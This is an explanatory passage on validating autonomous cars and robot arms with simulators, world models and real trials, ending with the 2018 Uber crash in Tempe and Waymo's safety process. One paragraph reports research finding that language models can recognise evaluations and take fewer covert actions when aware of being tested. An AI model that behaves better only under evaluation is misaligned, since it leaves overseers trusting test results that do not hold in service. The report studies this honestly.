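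They measured the mismatch with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest gap between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. If two paths are identical except that one runs a second late, the distance is 1. The track runs and their simulations were 5 to 11 apart, so a simulated run that passes with 3 metres to spare does not guarantee that the real car would pass too.

The five repeated simulations of a run also differed from one another, by about 1 to 4 on the same measure. LGSVL always gives the same result for the same inputs, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. F1 failed in two of its four track runs. If it would also fail in about half of all simulated runs, the simulator is accurate for F1, and the two passes on the track are not evidence of a false alarm. The team simulated each test only once before choosing among them, so they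 could not tell a test that always fails from one that fails occasionally.

Apollo's records showed what went wrong in the six failing runs. In the crash, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. So only one of the six failures began in the networks that detect obstacles, and testing those networks on stored laser data would probably have missed the other five.

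### A real car in virtual traffic

The track study shows that a simulator can pick out dangerous tests, but it doesn't show how often the car would crash in normal driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) estimate that rate using simulated drivers that are occasionally made to drive dangerously.

The surrounding vehicles normally follow a statistical model of human driving. A neural network decides when one of them should do something risky, such as cutting in or braking hard, and with what probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at training such a network, because almost nothing that happens in a run affects whether it ends in a crash. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and another driver's choice could lead to a crash in only three of them. The training program credits all 1,000 choices with the result,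 and noise from the other 997 obscures the useful information from those three. Feng and colleagues remove the steps where no choice could lead to a crash and train on the remaining steps joined together, which is what "dense" in the paper's title refers to.

The resulting traffic drives normally nearly all the time and makes a dangerous move at a well-chosen moment. Importance sampling then corrects the results. If the network makes a cut-in a hundred times as likely as usual, a crash that follows from it counts as a hundredth of a crash. Steps outside the critical moments need no correction because the traffic follows the ordinary model there.

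Feng and colleagues report that this makes the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. As with multilevel splitting, the gain depends on how rare crashes are. The method needs a rule for deciding which moments are critical. If the rule leaves out a dangerous kind of moment, the estimate is still right on average, because traffic in those moments behaves as usual. But crashes of that kind will be as rare in the test as on the road, and a tester may never see one.

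They used the trained traffic with a real automated car on a highway track and an urban one. A computer simulated the other vehicles, tracked the real car's position and sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car's software. No one can be hurt when a virtual truck cuts in, and the test includes the car's real brakes, tyres and delays. But because the software receives the virtual vehicles' positions directly, the test doesn't show whether the car's cameras would have detected them. Apollo's failure to detect the dummy could not have occurred with a virtual pedestrian.

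Virtual traffic also has to move like real traffic. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes another platform that mixes physical and virtual testing, and compares vehicle paths on it with paths recorded in the real world. The traffic patterns were broadly consistent, and the paper rates the platform's fidelity as high. However, vehicles on the platform oscillated more than those in the real-world recordings. This jitter might cause a false alarm if a car reacts to it by braking when it would not on the road.

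### Two simulators, two verdicts

Few teams can check their simulator on a track, but many can run the same test in a second simulator, and the results often differ. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies which concluded that testing in a single simulator is unreliable because some failures come from the simulator rather than the car.

Sorokin and colleagues compared two pairs of simulators, each with a simple one that takes little computing power and a detailed one. The simple simulators give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and move the car with simple equations. The detailed ones model the physics more fully, and one of them also models the laser scanner. The team ran 592 driving situations in both kinds. Both gave the same result, failure or no failure, in 78.5% of situations for Autoware Mini, a small version of an open-source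 driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

These figures make the less detailed simulators look better than they are. Almost all the agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of situations. When at least one reported a failure, both did only about 4% of the time for one driving system and 7% for the second. By the paper's figures, a fake simulator that always reported a pass would have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the less detailed one did.

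It is less clear which kind of error was more common. According to the text, the less detailed simulators missed failures much more often than they raised false alarms, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the opposite. Either way, the less detailed simulators found at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed ones found.

One response is to run every test in several detailed simulators and trust only the failures that occur in all of them. This removes many false alarms, but it multiplies the computation required and discards a real failure if only one simulator models its cause.

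### Search cheaply, confirm in detail

Multi-fidelity testing uses the cheap simulator to search and the detailed one to check. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, do this for the search for the most likely failure. Simply replaying a cheap failure in the detailed simulator often doesn't work, because small differences add up and the collision becomes a near miss. They use the cheap failure as a starting point instead:

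1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Replay its disturbances in the detailed simulator, and go to a moment shortly before the end.
3. From there, train a neural network to choose disturbances that cause a failure in the detailed simulator.
4. When it succeeds, move the starting point a few steps earlier and continue training.
5. Stop when the network can cause a failure from the beginning of the run. If it finds none from five starting points in a row, reject the cheap failure as a false alarm.

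The early rounds are short because they start near the end of the run, so the program often rejects false alarms at little cost.

The tested car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk and used a fixed formula, not a learned controller, to set its acceleration. The table compares a direct search in the detailed simulator with a search that starts from a failure found with little compute. A step is one update of the simulation.

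| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, starting from a cheap failure | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates every 0.5 s instead of every 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

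The time saved depends on how fast the simpler simulator runs. In the third row, 112,000 steps in the simpler simulator save 26,200 in the detailed one, so the method saves time only if a simpler step takes less than about a quarter as long. In the last row, it would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long. Koren and colleagues sometimes sped up the search by also reusing the network from the simpler simulator. This reduced the second and third rows to under 3,000 detailed steps, but in other trials it found no failure.

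The method also found a failure in DriveSim, a detailed simulator from Nvidia, with the same simple car. It used 265,450 steps that needed little compute, then 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. No direct search was run for comparison, but at that speed the 44,800 steps in the first row would take more than four days.

This approach handles false alarms well but does not address failures that have no counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that starting from failures found in that simulator could make the others harder to find. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one instructive failure, but a possibly critical flaw when the aim is to estimate a failure probability.

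Sorokin and colleagues try to reduce the number of missed failures by choosing which of two simulators to use for each test. Their program, SimFusion, trains a classifier on situations already run in both simulators to predict whether the two will agree on a new test. If the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, the test runs in the simulator that needs less computation. Otherwise, it runs in the more detailed one. An evolutionary search then creates new tests by combining and slightly changing the most dangerous ones so far.

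The table shows the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed per search. Every method was given the same search time, between 2.5 and 6 hours depending on the scenario, and the team repeated each search six times. The surrogate method skips the simulator when a fast statistical model can predict the result confidently.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
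|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Slower car cuts in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion ran the detailed simulator 3,085 times during these searches, 31% less often than the detailed-only method. The times exclude the runs that later confirmed the failures and the runs that produced the training data. Producing the data took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spreading those hours over six searches raises the average time per failure in the pedestrian scenario from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate method. For a team that searches only once, producing the training data would take longer than the search.

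Most of SimFusion's improvement seems to come from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier that chooses between them. SimFusion found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but its advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX.

They also checked for missed failures, which few such studies do. They sampled tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and ran them in the detailed one for the first time. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. So a pass in the simpler simulator was weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier had predicted that the two simulators would agree. All these comparisons are between simulators, and nobody repeated the failures with a real car.

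### Reusing near misses

Testers can also save time by reusing runs in which the car nearly failed. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a program called Foresee that does this. Foresee takes a run that ended without a collision and uses the recorded positions and speeds to find moments when another road user came close to the car's path. It then reruns only the few seconds around each moment, with a small change to the nearest road user, such as a different type of vehicle, which may be faster, or a random steering angle.

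Naziri and Stocco tested two neural-network driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, in CARLA. The best results came from taking 10-second clips around up to four moments in each run and making four changed versions of each clip. The table gives the average number of collisions in the new clips. SelfOracle is an earlier program that looks for unfamiliar camera images.

| Driving system | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
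|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| TransFuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |

Overall, Foresee found 2.3 times as many collisions as random selection and found them about 2.5 times as fast. Nearly all of this advantage came from InterFuser, and the difference for TransFuser was very small. For InterFuser, the researchers also tried a clip around every second of every run, which took about 43 days of computing. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions with 10-second clips, of which Foresee had caught 40%. Naziri and Stocco put Foresee's efficiency at roughly four times that of the exhaustive search.

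Foresee does not estimate how likely these collisions are. The new steering angle can be anything from full left to full right. Naziri and Stocco regard the clips as realistic because CARLA allows them, although a simulator also allows a driver to swerve into the next lane for no reason. The near miss is still informative because it shows where the car had little margin, but an engineer has to decide whether the collision Foresee produced from it matters.

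### Qualifying the simulator

Regulators now have to judge such evidence. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the first global rules for automated driving systems. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road tests to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also show that its test environments are credible.

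ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a common way to do that. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported its publication in November 2026. Under the specification, evidence is needed at three levels: how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. At the first level, for example, a manufacturer might compare simulated braking distances with measured ones. At the third, it might show that its testers did not use a simulator checked only on dry roads to test the car in rain. The document supports an application for approval under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it is a publicly available specification, not yet a full standard.

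The two leaders of the ISO project, Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, had already worked on such a procedure. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, which they wrote with colleagues, bases its approach on the conditions in which the car is meant to drive and the purpose of the test, and checks it against physical track tests. This seems sensible, because a simulator can be accurate enough for one question and useless for another. But an automatic search for failures makes it harder to judge whether the simulator is accurate enough, because the search moves towards extreme situations, where the simulator's makers are least likely to have measurements to compare it with.

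*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in five earlier frameworks for judging simulators. The frameworks rely largely on what a model's supplier declares about it, with few ways to check, and they assess one model at a time. A driving simulator combines models of tyres, sensors, weather and traffic, often from different suppliers, and there may be no measurements of the whole system to compare the combined models with. In the hesitating-pedestrian test, a small error in the car's path and another in the dummy's timing could together determine whether the car stopped.

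Testing in even a perfect simulator assumes that the controller behaves the same way under test as in service. This is reasonable for most learned controllers, since a braking network would treat a test differently only if its inputs looked different. But Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Some systems based on language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it did better when the records showed a model acting as an agent. Recognising a test does not necessarily change behaviour, but Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative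 Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. This evidence comes from language-model agents working on computer tasks, not from cars, but it would matter for a vehicle or robot that used such a model to make decisions.

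## Robot arms tested inside a video-generation model

Conventional simulators get harder to build as a machine's tasks become more varied. Fremont and colleagues had to make a 3D copy of an intersection to test one right turn. A robot that packs bags and clears tables on request may encounter thousands of objects, and engineers would have to model the shape, weight and friction of each one. Cloth and liquids are especially difficult to model. The alternative is to train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what the robot's cameras will show next, and to use its predictions as the simulated world. Google DeepMind tested its robot controllers this way in December 2025. Waymo has a similar simulator for its driverless cars.

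In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team started with Veo 2, a model that generates video from text. They trained it further on recordings of robots at work until it could generate the images that would follow, given an image of a scene and a list of the robot's next positions.

The system under test was a pair of robot arms at a table, with one camera above, one at the side and one on each wrist. Its learned controller, Gemini Robotics On-Device, takes the camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It learned from a year of demonstrations in which people operated such robots remotely. A simulated run works as follows:

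1. The controller receives the instruction and a starting image from each of the four cameras.
2. It outputs the next second of arm movements, at 50 commands per second.
3. The video model generates what the four cameras would record during those movements. It produces the four views as one tiled picture, which helps to keep them consistent.
4. The controller receives the generated images and chooses its next movements.
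5. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks the run as a success or a failure.

The controller and simulator run in a closed loop, so if the gripper misses a bunch of grapes, the next images should show the grapes still on the table, and the controller can try again. The simulator outputs only images, with no list of object positions from which a program could compute distances in metres, so there is no ready-made robustness score to guide a search for failures. The team chose the scenes in advance and did not run an automatic search.

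### Ranking eight controllers

The basic tests used five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The team varied the objects' positions, the surrounding clutter, the background and the wording of the instructions, some of which contained typing errors or were in Spanish. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The team tested eight versions of the controller on these combinations, both in the video model and on real robots. They ran more than 1,600 real trials in total, including later tests on altered scenes.

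The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. The rates themselves were too low. To measure errors in the ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\}$$

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the real success rate of version *i*. Suppose three versions succeed in 90%, 70% and 50% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the first two, each has a violation of 0.2 and the third has none, so the average is 0.13. If the simulator instead gives 60%, 45% and 30%, the violation is zero and the correlation is perfect, although every figure is at least 20 points too low. A developer can use such a simulator to choose which version to keep, but its figures would need at least a correction before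 a regulator could use them to estimate how often the robot fails.

### Dangers added to a photograph

To create unfamiliar scenes, the team had an image-editing model change a photograph from the overhead camera, following a written instruction such as "add a pink brush". A second version of Veo 2 then generated the matching views from the other three cameras, without anyone having to build a 3D model of the brush.

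They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up. They then recreated the scenes with real objects and tested five versions of the controller. For the best version, the video model predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the background more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. The correlation is limited evidence because it compares only a few conditions. With four points, unrelated figures would correlate this strongly in either direction about one time in seven.

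The videos also suggested why the controller failed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object. An engineer could not have learned from a success rate alone that the problem was in following the instruction.

For the safety tests, the team generated pairs of images and requests and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to keep only those in which the scene contained a hazard, the request was ambiguous or a person was in the way, and the danger was apparent only from the image and the request together. In one scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

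This is good evidence that the video model can reveal real faults, which would have been hard to look for directly without risking injury to someone's hand. But the study only describes examples. It doesn't report how many generated scenes led to unsafe behaviour or how many of those dangers disappeared on the real robot. To find dangers that the video model missed, the team would also have had to stage scenes with the real robot in which the simulated one had behaved safely.

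### A simulator that has seen few failures

The Gemini Robotics Team acknowledge that their video model has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one generated video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. This cannot normally happen in a conventional simulator, which keeps a record of every object, whereas a video model has to learn from examples that objects persist. The videos are also limited to eight seconds, since the team could not yet generate consistent views from all four cameras for a minute or more.

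Errors of this sort matter most if they turn failures into successes. In an example from *ProWorld* (2026), a gripper misses an object, but the generated video shows the object rising with the gripper. This happens partly because the training data consists largely of demonstrations recorded to show robots how to do a task. Most of them end well, so a network trained on them has few examples of what happens after a bad grasp.

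Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this problem directly. They took successful recordings and altered the movements, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They replayed the altered movements in a conventional simulator to see which failed, then gave the same movements to a world model that predicts both images and a success score. On one set of tasks, the model scored 79% of 484 failing sequences as successes. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure only about half the time, about as often as chance would give.

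Training the model on verified failures reduced the 79% to 30%. When the team repeated the training, the average was 38%. The training also raised the share of successful sequences that the model scored as failures from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but predicted failure for 99% of successes, so testers need to check both kinds of error. On a real arm, a model trained only on successes made predictions that looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failing movements. Training on failures as well reduced this to 10.

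World models also tend to miss the small changes in a scene that make the robot fail, which are exactly what a failure search is meant to find. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator. In one case, a controller's success rate in handling a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs where success changed sharply, which leaves more room to understate a change than to overstate it. Even so, the average errors were around 50 points or more, compared with at most 2 points when they reran the conventional simulator.

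None of these studies tested the Veo simulator, whose success rates were too low overall. It might still handle failures badly, turning some missed grasps into successes while spoiling many good runs by making objects appear. Comparing individual trials would settle this, but the team published only the rates.

*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards worse outcomes for the same robot movements. This reveals more of the real failures, but it also predicts failure in some runs that succeeded. Some of those runs were risky and may have succeeded by luck, so not all of the extra warnings are mistakes.

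Scoring the videos is another source of error. The Gemini Robotics Team had people score them, which is slow, and hopes to automate the task. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the automatic scorer gave scores averaging about one point higher than people's on a scale from 0 to 5. It sometimes rated videos as successful when almost nothing had moved.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Testers can correct a biased simulator without knowing why it is wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a large number of simulated trials and repeat a few trials both in simulation and on the real robot. The average difference within these pairs is an estimate of the simulator's bias:

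$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the success rate in *N* simulated trials. In the second term, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the real result of paired trial *i* and *f*<sub>i</sub> is its simulated result, each scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds in 82% of the simulated runs and 74% of the real ones. The corrected estimate is

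$$80\% + (74\% - 82\%) = 72\%$$

The uncertainty depends mostly on how often the two results in a pair differ. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for this example.

| Method | Pairs that disagree | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | – | ±12 points |
| Corrected simulation | 4 of 50 | ±8 points |
| Corrected simulation | 8 of 50 | ±11 points |
| Corrected simulation | 18 of 50 | ±17 points |

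In the last row, the pairs disagree about as often as they would if the simulated and real results were unrelated, so the simulator only adds noise and the tester would do better to ignore it. Running more simulations hardly helps, because with eight disagreements, even a million simulated trials would leave a margin of about 11 points.

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot arm and a conventional physics simulator. They tested a controller that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and gave it other objects to pick up. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method needed over a quarter fewer real trials for the same precision. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in trials was over a fifth. When they tested that controller only from easier starting positions, both the correlation and the reduction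 fell to about zero.

The method requires the real trials to be a random sample of the situations in the simulated set. If the testers pick only scenes that are easy to set up, they correct for the wrong bias. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real ones, and Badithela and colleagues suggest trying it with video models. The Gemini Robotics Team already had the paired trials needed to do this.

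The correction is much less useful for rare failures. If a robot injures someone in one trial out of 1,000, there is a 95% chance that 50 real trials contain no injury. If the simulator shows none in those trials either, the correction is zero, even if the simulator cannot represent the injury.

### Crashes rendered from road recordings

Video models generate the whole scene, whereas a more restricted kind of learned simulator reconstructs a real one and lets testers move things around in it. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test driving networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Its neural renderer, trained on recordings of about 20 seconds of real driving, can show the street from positions the recording car never occupied and with other vehicles removed or moved.

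A network receives the rendered images and plans a path, a conventional program converts the path into steering and braking, and simple equations calculate the car's motion. The renderer then produces the next images. In each test, another vehicle stands in the lane, comes head-on or crosses from the side, and the two will collide in about four seconds unless the car reacts. The team designed these scenarios by hand, following European crash-avoidance tests. They used 14 recordings and ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, direction and speed.

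The tests covered two networks, UniAD and VAD, with and without a conventional program that adjusts the planned path to avoid detected objects. They also included, for comparison, a simple rule that brakes if an object is less than two seconds ahead. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Controller | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
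| UniAD with path adjustment | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD with path adjustment | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |

The braking rule used UniAD's own detections and avoided most stationary vehicles, so UniAD evidently detected them but its planner did not react. The rule's collision rate was 100% in the head-on scenarios because braking alone cannot prevent that kind of crash. The path adjustment also caused some crashes, because it moves each point of the path separately and sometimes steered the car into the other vehicle.

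Ljungbergh and colleagues checked whether the rendered images caused the collisions. On the original recordings, UniAD's planned path after three seconds was on average 1.16 metres from the human driver's with real images and 1.24 metres with rendered ones. In the crash scenarios, the networks usually detected the other vehicle at the distances that matter. These results make it unlikely that poor rendering caused most of the collisions. However, nobody repeated the crashes with a real car. The images also deteriorate when objects are very close, the renderer cannot handle pedestrians or rain, and the simulated car has no delays or skidding.

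Some later networks do little better. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports collisions in 59.4% of runs for a newer driving model, and *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports 52.7% for another, SparseDrive. Training on generated dangerous scenes can greatly reduce collisions. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) lowered SparseDrive's rate to 12.2% with scenes that targeted the network's weaknesses. But simple rule-based scenes that matched two of NeuroNCAP's three crash types lowered it to 17.9%, so some of the improvement may come from training on scenes that resemble the test.

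### Letting language models propose the cases

NeuroNCAP still depends on people to choose the crash types. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two language models running on a laptop for this instead. They tested a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles, which it sensed with seven laser beams.

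This falsification search uses a language model in place of an optimiser. The model reads a description of the robot, the room and the safety requirements, and proposes layouts of tiles and obstacles. A second language model criticises each layout, and the first revises it. A conventional program then checks the format and runs the layout 50 times in the simulator. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits too few tiles, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise, it must propose a layout different from its recent attempts.

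Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of the language models' layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with one random set and 79.6% with the other, which had more obstacles. It succeeded less often and collided more with the language models' layouts. But the language models usually chose the maximum of ten movable obstacles and twenty tiles, and sometimes broke the rules by adding more obstacles. Without a comparison to random layouts with just as many obstacles and tiles, it is hard to tell whether the models' layouts were harder because of how they were arranged or mostly because they were fuller.

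The models also describe each layout in words, which could help engineers group failures. Two of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. But these descriptions need checking against the runs. One described a revised layout as more reliable because it left a clear corridor at the start. Over 50 runs, collisions fell from 144 to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs, up from 2.

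## Robotaxi failures on public roads: Uber in 2018 and Waymo in 2026

Learned controllers already drive cars on public roads, and when they fail, investigators and regulators publish some of the details. Readers can use these records to compare the dangers a company prepared for with the ones its cars met. In two unusually well-documented cases, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and Waymo recalled its driverless taxis several times in 2026.

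### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the lit road more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The table shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

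| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
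| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It could have calculated her sideways motion from her successive positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

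The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but no alarm told the operator to do so. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

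Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If a car brakes at a constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, its speed at impact is

$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$$

Uber let the software brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. Full braking on that road, at about 9 metres per second squared, would just have stopped the car in time if the brakes had responded instantly. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would still have hit her at over 30 miles per hour. To avoid her, the software had to predict earlier that she would cross.

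The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency.

### What a hazard analysis would have needed

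Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them, and its training course used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation. Its cars had also driven the same route about 50,000 times. But Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. To do a hazard analysis, someone would mainly have needed to compare what the trainers knew with the assumptions built into the software.

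An STPA team would have started with the command to brake and asked when withholding it is hazardous, such as when a person is walking into the car's path. The team would then have asked why the software might withhold it, and an engineer could have found the answer in the tracking code, which erased an object's history when its label changed. Finding that flaw in the code is much easier than predicting which images will mislead a neural network. Records of ordinary drives would have shown that labels sometimes change, and the team would not have needed to foresee the specific case, in which the software labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle and then as an unknown object.

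The same analysis could have covered the rest of the crash. The one-second delay is a braking command that comes too late. The operator is also a controller, and she received no feedback while the software waited. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and kept Volvo's system on.

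This is easy to say in hindsight. In a real analysis, the team might have listed hundreds of scenarios and accepted this one because an operator was there to brake. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join "the software does not brake" and "the operator does not brake". If the analysts had assumed that operators are inattentive 1% of the time, they would have been badly wrong about this trip, when the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB points to research showing that people monitor automation worse when it rarely fails. Improving the software can therefore make the operator a weaker safeguard, and an analysis that treats operator attention as a fixed number would not account for this.

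### What a simulated search would have needed

A search for failures could have found this crash only if the testers allowed simulated pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. A constraint that makes everyone in the simulation obey traffic laws would have excluded it.

The testers would also have needed to simulate the labelling errors. In a simple simulator that gives the planning software the correct label for each object, the woman would have been labelled a pedestrian throughout, the software would have kept her earlier positions, and the car might well have stopped. To reproduce the failure, the testers could have simulated realistic laser data for a person pushing a bicycle. It would have been easier to treat the label as a disturbance that the search program could change at any time step. Adaptive stress testing could then search for the most likely sequence of label changes that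 leads to a collision.

If the simulation had assumed that the operator always braked in time, every run would have passed. The testers would have had to leave her out or model how often operators look away.

Simulations after the crash suggest that the tools of the time could represent it. Uber reran the events with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for crossings outside a crosswalk. The simulated car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo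 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. All these tests started from a known crash, so they do not show that a search would have found it beforehand.

The 50,000 drives on the route were limited evidence of safety. Even if the software had never changed, completing them without such a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000 drives. That rate would also be for the car with operators who could intervene, not for the software alone.

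### Waymo's process and its reference driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody behind the wheel and says it provides over half a million trips a week.

Waymo says it combines hazard analysis, simulation and road data. Engineers use hazard analysis to identify dangerous situations and set requirements. They test how the software handles specific traffic conflicts, both in simulation and on closed tracks, and simulate longer drives before releasing a new version. They monitor the cars on the road and use what they learn to update the tests. Waymo's recall filings give some independent detail on this last step. A Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, and a Safety Board decides on recalls.

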